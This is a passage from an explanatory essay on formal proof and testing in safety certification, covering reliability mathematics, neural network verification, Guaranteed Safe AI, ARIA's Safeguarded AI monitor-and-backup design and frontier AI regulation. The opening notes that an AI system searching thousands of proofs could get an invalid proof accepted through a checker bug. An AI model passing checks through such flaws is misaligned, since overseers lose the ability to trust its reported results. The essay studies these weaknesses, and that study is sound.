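AI proofs also put more weight on the proof checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. That is true only if the checker has no bug that lets an invalid proof through. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed that a bug made Lean accept a few lines as a valid proof of the theorem, when Anthropic's real proof took 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. An AI system that tries thousands of proofs until the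 checker accepts one could hit such a bug by accident. Several independent checkers for Lean proofs already exist, and a certifier could ask for a second one, as RATP did with the rules in Atelier B.

AI has also made proof-like reasoning a useful way to find bugs. *FM-Agent* (2026) presents a system in which a language model writes a specification for each function and then reasons through the code step by step, as in the midpoint proof. The system found 522 new bugs in four programs, 339 of them in one compiler. When the researchers skipped the step-by-step reasoning and just asked the model whether the compiler's code met its specifications, it found 57 bugs in the compiler. The method is not sound, because a language model can reason incorrectly, so a developer could not claim credit for it under DO-333.

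Full proof may find bugs that AI review overlooks. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the company's proofs about critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. This is a company's account of its own work, but it agrees with the SHOLIS result, where provers found many faults that reviewers had missed.

### Where the faults were

Three of these studies tested software after its developers had proved part of it, and recorded where the faults were:

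| Software | Proved code | Specification or model | Unproved code around it | Proof tools or runtime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues), mistranslations and the PowerPC bugs | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| lean-zip (kirancodes) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table includes Verdi's memory failure among the 11, as Fonseca and colleagues did. It omits SHOLIS because King and colleagues recorded which activity found each fault, and the faults were often found before the proofs were finished.

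The zeros are good evidence because all three groups searched hard in places where similar unproved software often fails. They justify asking for fewer tests of whether proved code meets its specification. But they do not give a failure rate, because none of the groups ran the software for a known time under normal conditions. The counts in the other columns partly depend on where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and warned that they might have undercounted bugs elsewhere.

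A certifier can still use the table to decide where tests are most needed. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that checks only the specification, the tools and the interface layer, not the proved code. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

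## Combining proof and test results in one estimate of failure

A certifier with both a proof and a clean test record may want to combine them into a single estimate of the chance that the software fails the next time someone needs it. A proof cannot supply that number directly because, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, a flawed proof does not show how often the software will fail. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) make the same complaint about development standards in general, seeing no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions keeps the failure rate below a given threshold.

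*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) instead treats a proof as evidence about whether the software is perfect, meaning that it will never violate its critical safety properties, however long it runs. A perfect program may still break minor requirements. The safety properties are the ones the system ought to have, whether or not anyone wrote them down correctly, so a valid proof against a flawed specification does not show that the program is perfect. An assessor can only give a probability that the program is perfect.

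That probability is already useful, because a perfect program handles any number of demands (occasions when it has to act) without failing. The chance of a failure-free service life is therefore at least the probability of perfection. Suppose a system will face 10,000 demands and its owner wants to be 90% sure that it will handle them all correctly. Without any belief in perfection, the owner would need a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per demand. A 90% probability of perfection gives the same assurance. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that regulators would accept it alone, because there is still a 10% chance that the program is imperfect, and an imperfect program might fail on one flight in a hundred. Tests are needed to limit that risk.

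### Two channels, one possibly perfect

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that the software is perfect. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

After Knight and Leveson's experiment, an assessor cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby showed that multiplication is legitimate if one of the two numbers is a probability of imperfection. Call the tested channel A and the possibly perfect one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect:

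```
P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
             = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)
             = pA × pB
```

The first line holds because B can fail only if it is imperfect. It is pessimistic because it allows for an imperfect B that fails every time A does. The second line holds because whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next, so learning that B is imperfect gives an assessor no information about whether A will fail on this demand. A failure of B on this demand would be informative, because it would suggest that the demand was hard.

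The result requires that either channel can make the system safe by itself and that the two share almost no equipment. It also treats pA and pB as known numbers, but assessors only ever have beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If A fails a test because its engineers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor should worry that B's engineers misunderstood it too.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some fault common to both channels defeats the whole system:

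```
P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB
```

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. If better tests and a better proof brought pA and pB down to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, more proof about B hardly changes the estimate, so the assessor's time is better spent on what the channels have in common.

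A later method avoids C by asking how confident the assessor is in each number. If the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident of the same for pB, the chance that at least one belief is wrong is at most 5% + 10%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The rule sets no limit on how bad the system might be if either belief is wrong.

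### One program after n clean tests

Most software has no second channel. For a single program, let c be the probability of perfection before testing. With probability 1 − c the program is imperfect and fails on a fraction q of demands. A perfect program always passes n tests, and an imperfect one passes them all with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a program with n clean tests is imperfect is

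(1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ / (c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ).

An imperfect program fails on the next demand with probability q, so the expected failure probability is

(1 − c)q(1 − q)ⁿ / (c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ).

Nobody knows q, so a cautious assessor uses the value that makes this expression largest. A program with a tiny q rarely fails, and one with a large q would almost certainly have failed a test, so the worst value lies in between, usually not far from 1/n. For 1,000 tests and c = 0.5, it is about 0.00128, or one failure in 780 demands. A program with that failure rate has a 28% chance of passing every test. The clean record therefore lowers the probability of imperfection from 50% to 22%, and the estimated probability of failure on a demand is 0.22 × 0.00128, or about 0.00028.

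A real assessor would spread their doubt over many values of q, but this cannot make the answer worse. Let u be a program's chance of passing n tests. Its chance of passing them and then failing the next is u − u^((n+1)/n). The graph of this expression bends downwards, so its average over several values of u is never more than its value at their average. Replacing the spread with a single q that has the same average u therefore leaves the denominator unchanged and can only increase the numerator. Strigini and Povyakalo prove a more general version, and their formula for surviving future demands reduces to the one above for a single demand.

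The formula gives these results:

| Prior probability of perfection, c | Highest expected failure probability after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reach one in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 1.1 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.00028 | 280 million |
| 0.9 | 0.00004 | 39 million |
| 0.99 | 0.000004 | 3.7 million |

In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues calculated 0.000039 for c = 0.9 and 1,000 tests, which agrees with the table.

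When c is zero, the test results cancel out of the formula, leaving q, which could be anything up to 1. Adding some other belief helps only a little. Bishop and colleagues considered an expert who is 99% sure before testing that the failure probability is below 0.0005. After 1,000 clean tests the worst case is 0.000504, and no amount of further testing brings it below 0.0005. If the same expert also sees a 50% chance of perfection, the worst case after 1,000 tests is 0.00019, and it keeps falling as tests accumulate.

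For the most demanding claims, in the last column, an assessor with c = 0.9 would need 39 million realistic tests, while testing alone would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours. The comparison is rough because the table counts demands instead of hours and gives an average over the assessor's beliefs, not a confidence level. Few developers could run even 39 million such tests before release. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest making a more modest claim for a product's early life and strengthening it as the product runs without failure.

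The estimate also depends on assuming the worst case for q. An assessor with no idea of q might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, but this gives a much lower estimate, even though it sounds cautious to assume that an imperfect program fails half the time on average. Almost all such programs would fail within the first few tests, so a clean record counts as overly strong evidence that the program is perfect. With c = 0.5 and 1,000 tests, the estimated probability of failure is about one in a million, some 280 times lower than in the worst case.

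### Where the prior probability could come from

The estimate now depends on c, for which Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources. A company might point to earlier products that it made in the same way and that turned out to be perfect. Or it might know what share of faults its proofs and reviews usually catch, and estimate how many were there to begin with. Both require knowing that a past program had no faults left, which nobody can know. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore propose accepting past products that were almost perfect, and replacing the zero in the calculation with a very small failure probability. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues apply a similar idea, a "quasi-perfect" channel, to two-channel systems in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

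A high value of c is also hard to justify from past products. A simple rule for predicting from an unbroken run of k successes puts the chance of another at (k + 1)/(k + 2), so a company would need 98 perfect products to justify c = 0.99. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, and the lower figure would take about 10,000 perfect products. In practice the estimate would have to rest on judgement, and they admit that nobody has experience of making such judgements. Weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well, as Strigini and Povyakalo note, because they soon find out whether they were right, but an engineer who declares a program 99% likely to be perfect may never find out.

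Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed testing the theory by experiment. Studies of CompCert and other proved software provide initial evidence. They suggest a high c for proved code measured against its specification, but a much lower c for the whole running system, which is the value the formula requires.

The result is not very sensitive to c in the middle of the range. An assessor who uses 0.9 when only 0.5 is justified gets a result seven times too low. That error is serious, but much smaller than the 280-fold error from a careless choice of q.

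A single failure in testing invalidates the argument, because a program that has failed is not perfect. After a repair, testing starts again and someone has to justify a new c. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because engineers react in much the same way when a supposedly faultless product fails.

### Errors that proof and tests share

Like the simpler formula for failure-free running, this one assumes that the tests resemble use and that someone notices every failure. If one real demand in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the program fails on all of these, its failure probability is 0.001 however many tests it passes. The double data spike on the Qantas A330 was such a case. The probability of perfection is less exposed to this problem because it does not depend on how often each demand occurs. A developer can therefore carry it over to a new use if the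 possible demands and the right responses stay the same.

A wrong specification is more dangerous because it can mislead both the prover and the testers. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, monitoring software treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified. A proof against that requirement would have succeeded, and so would a test that took its expected results from it.

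Such an error can easily account for most of the estimated failure probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the specification is wrong in a way that also corrupts the expected test results, and that the program would then fail on one demand in 100. This adds about 0.0001 to the estimate, more than twice the 0.00004 that the formula gives for c = 0.9 and 1,000 tests.

Safety engineers call an argument that draws on separate lines of evidence "multi-legged". An edition of Britain's Defence Standard 00-55 suggested one leg of proof and one of statistical testing. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compared using such arguments to building a system from diverse parts. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, then modelled a claim that a system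 fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In their model, the system passes both its proof and 4,602 tests, but the specification may be wrong, and so may the oracle used to decide whether each test passed.

| Assessor's beliefs | Doubt with proof only | Doubt with tests only | Doubt with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification and oracle each 80% likely to be right, and 10% likely to be wrong together | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
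| A different set of beliefs, with more trust in the proof process | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |

The proof reduced the doubt left by the tests only from 7.4% to 6.2%. If the two legs had been independent, multiplying the doubts in the first row would have left less than 1%. When Littlewood and Wright assumed a stronger link between errors in the specification and errors in the oracle, adding the proof slightly increased the doubt. In their model, every program passes a proof against a wrong specification, so a successful proof is partly evidence that the specification is wrong.

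Littlewood and Wright also found beliefs for which good test results alone would lower an assessor's confidence in the claim. Their imagined assessor was initially 99.6% confident in the claim, but expected about seven failures in 17,921 tests. When none appeared, a broken oracle became one of the most likely explanations. Its probability rose from 0.6% to 47%, and confidence in the claim fell to 67%. Littlewood and Wright found these numbers by searching for a paradox, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. The practical lesson is to check the oracle separately when a test record looks too good.

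### What nuclear regulators accept

The primary protection system at Sizewell B was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim was possible for the simpler secondary system. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the quality of the development process and extensive static analysis. Statistical tests supported it with high confidence, but only after the reactor had received its licence.

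At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that if experts were reasonably confident that the probability of failure was no more than one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues calculated that an expert who is 99% confident of one in 10,000 can guarantee only about one in 100, because the system might fail every time if the claim is wrong. To guarantee one in 1,000 without further tests, the expert would have to be 99.91% confident of one in 10,000.

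Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now asks for two legs. According to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the first is "production excellence", which covers good development practice and the supplier's own tests. The second is an independent examination of the finished product, including static analysis. The two legs therefore do not correspond simply to proof and testing. Strengthening one leg may reduce what ONR asks of the other, but both must be sound. If the independent examination finds many faults, the operator must correct them and also re-examine the whole production process for similar errors.

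ONR highly recommends statistical testing but wants the case for software to rest mainly on non-statistical evidence. It also says that when the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of those systems uses a computer, another should not. This resembles the arrangement Littlewood and Rushby analysed, but inspectors weigh the legs of the safety case by judgement instead of multiplying probabilities.

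ONR still limits claims for a single computer-based system to one failure in 10,000 demands (0.0001). Showing that rate with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. A developer who put c at 0.9 could calculate a rate of 0.00004 after only 1,000 tests, but that is below the lowest figure ONR accepts. ONR says advances in software engineering might one day justify a lower limit, subject to assessment.

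## Proofs about neural networks and the proposal to require them

The program that runs a neural network is short, and an engineer could prove it correct much as Airbus proves its C functions. But the network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight, so there is no detailed design to prove the network against. Researchers instead prove that the output stays within a stated range for every input in a stated region.

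### How to bound an output

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a number if it is positive and otherwise pass on zero. In symbols, a ReLU computes max(0, x).

Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs. One computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges shows only that the output is between 0 and 2. The engineer then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU gives 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU gives 0 and the sum is again at most 1, which completes the proof.

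Each ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 of them could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical tools keep narrowing the range of possible inputs to each ReLU until most can only be on or only be off, and check both cases for the rest.

### The ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and worried that this was too large for certified avionics hardware. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes.

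Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six layers. If the layers are equal in size, it has about 13,000 weights. The five outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

One property is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

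```
1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800                     (feet)
−0.06 ≤ direction of other aircraft ≤ 0.06 (radians)
heading of other aircraft ≥ 3.10           (radians, relative to own)
own speed ≥ 980, other's speed ≥ 960       (feet per second)
⇒ score(clear of conflict) is not the lowest
```

Their tool, Reluplex, proved this for all 42 networks they tried, in about 11 minutes each. But the proof covers only a narrow region. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cross the 300-foot band of distances in about 0.15 seconds. The proof also doesn't establish which turn the network recommends or whether that turn would prevent a collision. To prove that the turn would prevent one, engineers would have to add a model of how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later.

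They tried ten properties in all. These five show the range of outcomes:

| Property | Result | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 of 42 networks | 8 hours |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 of 45, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never the worst advice | False for 35 of 36 | 23 hours |
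| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": now "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tried | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tried | – |

The 35 failures in the third row were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, so the property was wrong, not the networks. The failure in the fourth row was a real disagreement with the original table. Earlier simulations had shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The tool probably failed on the last property because the region that property covered was almost the whole range of inputs.

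Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### Larger networks and smaller regions

Since 2020, researchers have compared their neural network verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a team has good reason to have its tool return no answer when the result is uncertain.

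The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, narrows ranges on graphics processors and splits cases where necessary, much as in the example with two ReLUs. It also handles transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The 2026 problems still included ACAS Xu, along with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, some 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much can be proved about it, because the size of the input region also matters. Reluplex returned no answer for a network with 300 ReLUs when the region covered nearly every possible encounter, while a far larger network can be manageable if the region is tiny. A typical claim about an image classifier is that its label for one photograph stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than some small δ. This property, called local robustness, has to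 be proved again for each new photograph.

Frontier language models have far more weights still, but the harder problem is stating a property worth proving. An engineer can write "distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet" as a region of inputs, but nobody knows how to do the same for "every request that would help someone build a weapon". A developer might one day prove that swapping one word in one sentence leaves a model's next word unchanged, but a regulator would learn very little from that proof.

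### Proofs that rounding can break

Most of these proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. A common format for network weights, 32-bit floating point, cannot represent 16,777,217, so a computer using that format gets 16,777,216 when it adds 1 to 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic, a network that computes max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x) outputs 1 for every x from 0 to 20 million, and a tool could easily prove that the output never falls below 0.5 in that range. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the output at x = 16,777,216 is 0. The order of operations also affects the result. Adding 1 to that number twice leaves it unchanged, but adding 1 + 1 to it gives 16,777,218. A graphics processor and an aircraft's computer may add in different orders, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

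Real networks seldom use such large numbers, but small errors can still matter when an output is close to the limit. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched for such cases and found images that fooled networks that a verifier had reported as robust.

The proof tool may also round numbers. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues said this increased their confidence but did not guarantee soundness. Aviation's DO-333 gives credit only for sound analysis, so an applicant would first have to establish that the tool's analysis is sound.

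VNN-COMP's organisers had trouble with rounding in their own scoring. They used to accept a counterexample that broke a property only if a small error was allowed, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would be right under the rules. In 2026 they began checking inputs without tolerance and running each network on one fixed version of the reference software. A counterexample that works only if the output may be off by 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference software rounds too.

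An engineer can allow for rounding error by proving a slightly stricter limit than required. If rounding can shift an output by at most 0.001 and the limit is 1, a proof that the exact output stays below 0.999 is enough. The verification tool can also write out its proof for a separate program to check in exact arithmetic.

### Aviation's rules for trained software

EASA calls the evidence it wants about trained models "learning assurance". A developer has to show that the data and the training process produced a model that will also work on inputs that were not in its training data. In the ForMuLA project, EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace studied whether formal methods could provide some of this evidence. According to MLEAP, a later EASA project, their 2023 report identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet some of the objectives in EASA's guidance. MLEAP used ACAS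 Xu as one of its three test cases.

EASA had MLEAP examine whether the data are representative, whether the model generalises to new inputs, and whether the model is robust. Proof is best suited to robustness, because the engineer needs only the network and a region of inputs. A proof can also show that the network never produces a forbidden output anywhere in a region, as with ACAS Xu.

The other two depend on data and testing. Suppose a developer trains a network to recognise runways and proves that it is robust around each of 10,000 photographs. If all the photographs show clear days, the developer has no evidence about how the network performs in snow at dusk, and cannot discover this gap by proving things about the network. Robustness also doesn't make the answers right, since a network that labels every picture "runway" is perfectly robust. The developer has to compare the data with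 the conditions the aircraft will meet, and measure accuracy on pictures kept out of training.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, and *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (Avionics and Testing Innovations) explains that EASA has left generative AI for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal that will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

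The industry's joint standard for machine learning is also late. SAE International, an American engineering body, calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. The responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting explanations and worked cases to follow in 2027. Until the standard appears, a developer who has proved something about a network must negotiate credit for the proof case by case, as Airbus once did for unit proof.

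### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Some researchers want proofs about far more than small regions of inputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. They would need three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world
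- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking by others, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls part of an electricity grid. The world model would contain equations for how each switching decision changes the load on the power lines, and probabilities for demand and equipment failures. The specification might be that the AI adds no more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a blackout. The verifier would have to prove that the AI stays within that limit.

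The case for the proposal is that tests only show how a system behaves in the situations tested, and a highly autonomous system will meet situations nobody thought of. A proof covers everything the world model allows. People who rely on the proof can check it themselves, so they don't have to trust the AI or its developer.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the proposal moves the difficulty into the world model and the specification. Engineers know the equations for electric current well, but a proof would also require them to describe storms, tired operators and hackers. The difficulty is much greater in other cases, such as proving that a machine which makes DNA to order will never produce anything dangerous. That would require a mathematical account of what any DNA sequence could do in a human body, and the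 proof would not protect anyone if the account were wrong.

Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, is more optimistic about what engineers can model. He and Max Tegmark argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, so people should build systems whose limits follow from mathematics and physics. On this view, engineers can choose designs simple enough to verify by proof, such as hardware that erases its secret keys when somebody tampers with it, so they don't have to model everything.

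The record in aviation and railways supports the critics' view of where errors would occur. Airbus's analysts worked from an incomplete list of ways an air data unit could fail, and Matra's proof for line 14 relied on track data that contained many errors. But the record also supports Omohundro on narrow devices, because RATP and Matra got a driverless metro to work by choosing a design with a safe state and a small programming language. His answer is weakest for a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot's effects depend on what people do with its output, and changing the hardware doesn't make those people easier to model.

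### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the £59 million programme, which Dalrymple started. The programme's first plan, from 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

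In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the training to tools for modelling and proof. In May 2026 the new programme director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

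ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme has therefore shifted from guarantees about what an AI system does to those about what AI systems build. It runs until the end of 2027.

One design Ammann describes uses a neural network without requiring engineers to prove much about it. The network controls the equipment, a monitor watches it, and a simple backup controller takes over if necessary. If the network sets the speed of a pump that fills a tank, for example, the monitor allows each setting only if the backup could still stop the tank overflowing afterwards. The engineer then has to prove only that the monitor and backup work, whatever the network does. The design needs a reliable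 model of the tank and a safe action to fall back on. A chatbot has a safe action, which is to refuse, but its monitor would have to recognise a harmful answer, which again nobody can specify.

### When AI writes the proof

AI systems now write very large proofs. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported. A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code.

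*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on his Xena blog, explains what readers should check before accepting such a proof. They should first check that the formal statement matches the claim in words. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

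Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code checks only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have overestimated what the code verified.

Checking the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. That reasoning works for a famous theorem, since a garbled version would probably be false, but it does not apply to software, because a specification with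 a missing requirement is easier to satisfy than a complete one.

The reader must then run the checker. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A certifier that wants to check such proofs without relying on the developer will need similar equipment.

For certifiers, AI makes proofs easier to produce, so a larger share of the work is in the specification. Ammann likewise writes that trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Her programme is funding tools that look for odd cases and hidden assumptions. Better provers should help with neural networks too, but they can't prove properties that nobody can state, and for some true bounds on large networks, even the shortest proof may be too long to write down.

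### Proofs about the software around a model

A developer of frontier AI also runs a great deal of ordinary software, and much of what a regulator cares about depends on it. One example is the program that controls access to a model's weights, which a thief could copy and use without any safeguards. A rule for it might be:

```
weights leave the secure store
⇒ two different authorised people have approved this transfer
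```

The rule that both approvals are needed to release the model's weights is as precise as the emergency-brake rule on the Paris metro. A proof would have to show that no path through the access program releases the weights without both approvals. Its difficulty depends on the size of that program, not the size of the model. The proof would also still hold after retraining, because new weights are just a new file to protect, whereas a proof about the network's outputs would have to be redone.

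Projects of this kind are under way outside AI companies. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a plan announced in April 2026 to formally verify the Signal messaging protocol and the code that implements it. An earlier American programme put formally verified components, including seL4, into a helicopter, where they withstood sustained attack by testers.

The rule above leaves familiar gaps. It does not protect weights that an engineer has already copied to another machine, and it assumes that nobody has stolen an approver's password. An attacker might also read the weights through a leak that the hardware model omits, as Roche did with the keys in Infineon's chips. Even perfect protection of the weights would not control what the network does for an authorized customer.

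## The evidence that frontier AI rules accept today

The European Union, California and New York have each written rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. None of these rules requires a mathematical proof. Developers mainly use tests to show what a model can do and what it tends to do, and they largely write the standard that the results have to meet.

### Three sets of rules

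The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, and to reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must examine four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and what safety margin it needs. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, with its test results and its reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

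The Code calls for state-of-the-art tests that others could reproduce. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026.

The Code comes closest to proof in its list of possible safeguards, which includes techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, whose co-author Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, aims to provide such guarantees. A developer with one could describe it in its report, but the Code does not name any test that the guarantee would replace, so the developer would have to negotiate credit for it.

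California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they are not required to use any. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

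New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that replaced most of these provisions with duties like California's. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

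| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who produces the evidence | The developer and, in most cases, independent evaluators | The developer | The developer |
| Who checks it | The AI Office, which does not have to approve a release | Nobody has to before release; the attorney general can sue | Nobody has to before release; a new state office oversees developers |
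| Standard | State-of-the-art tests, and risk within limits the developer sets and justifies | The developer's published framework | The developer's published framework |
| Mathematical proof | Not required; quantitative guarantees appear as a possible safeguard | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

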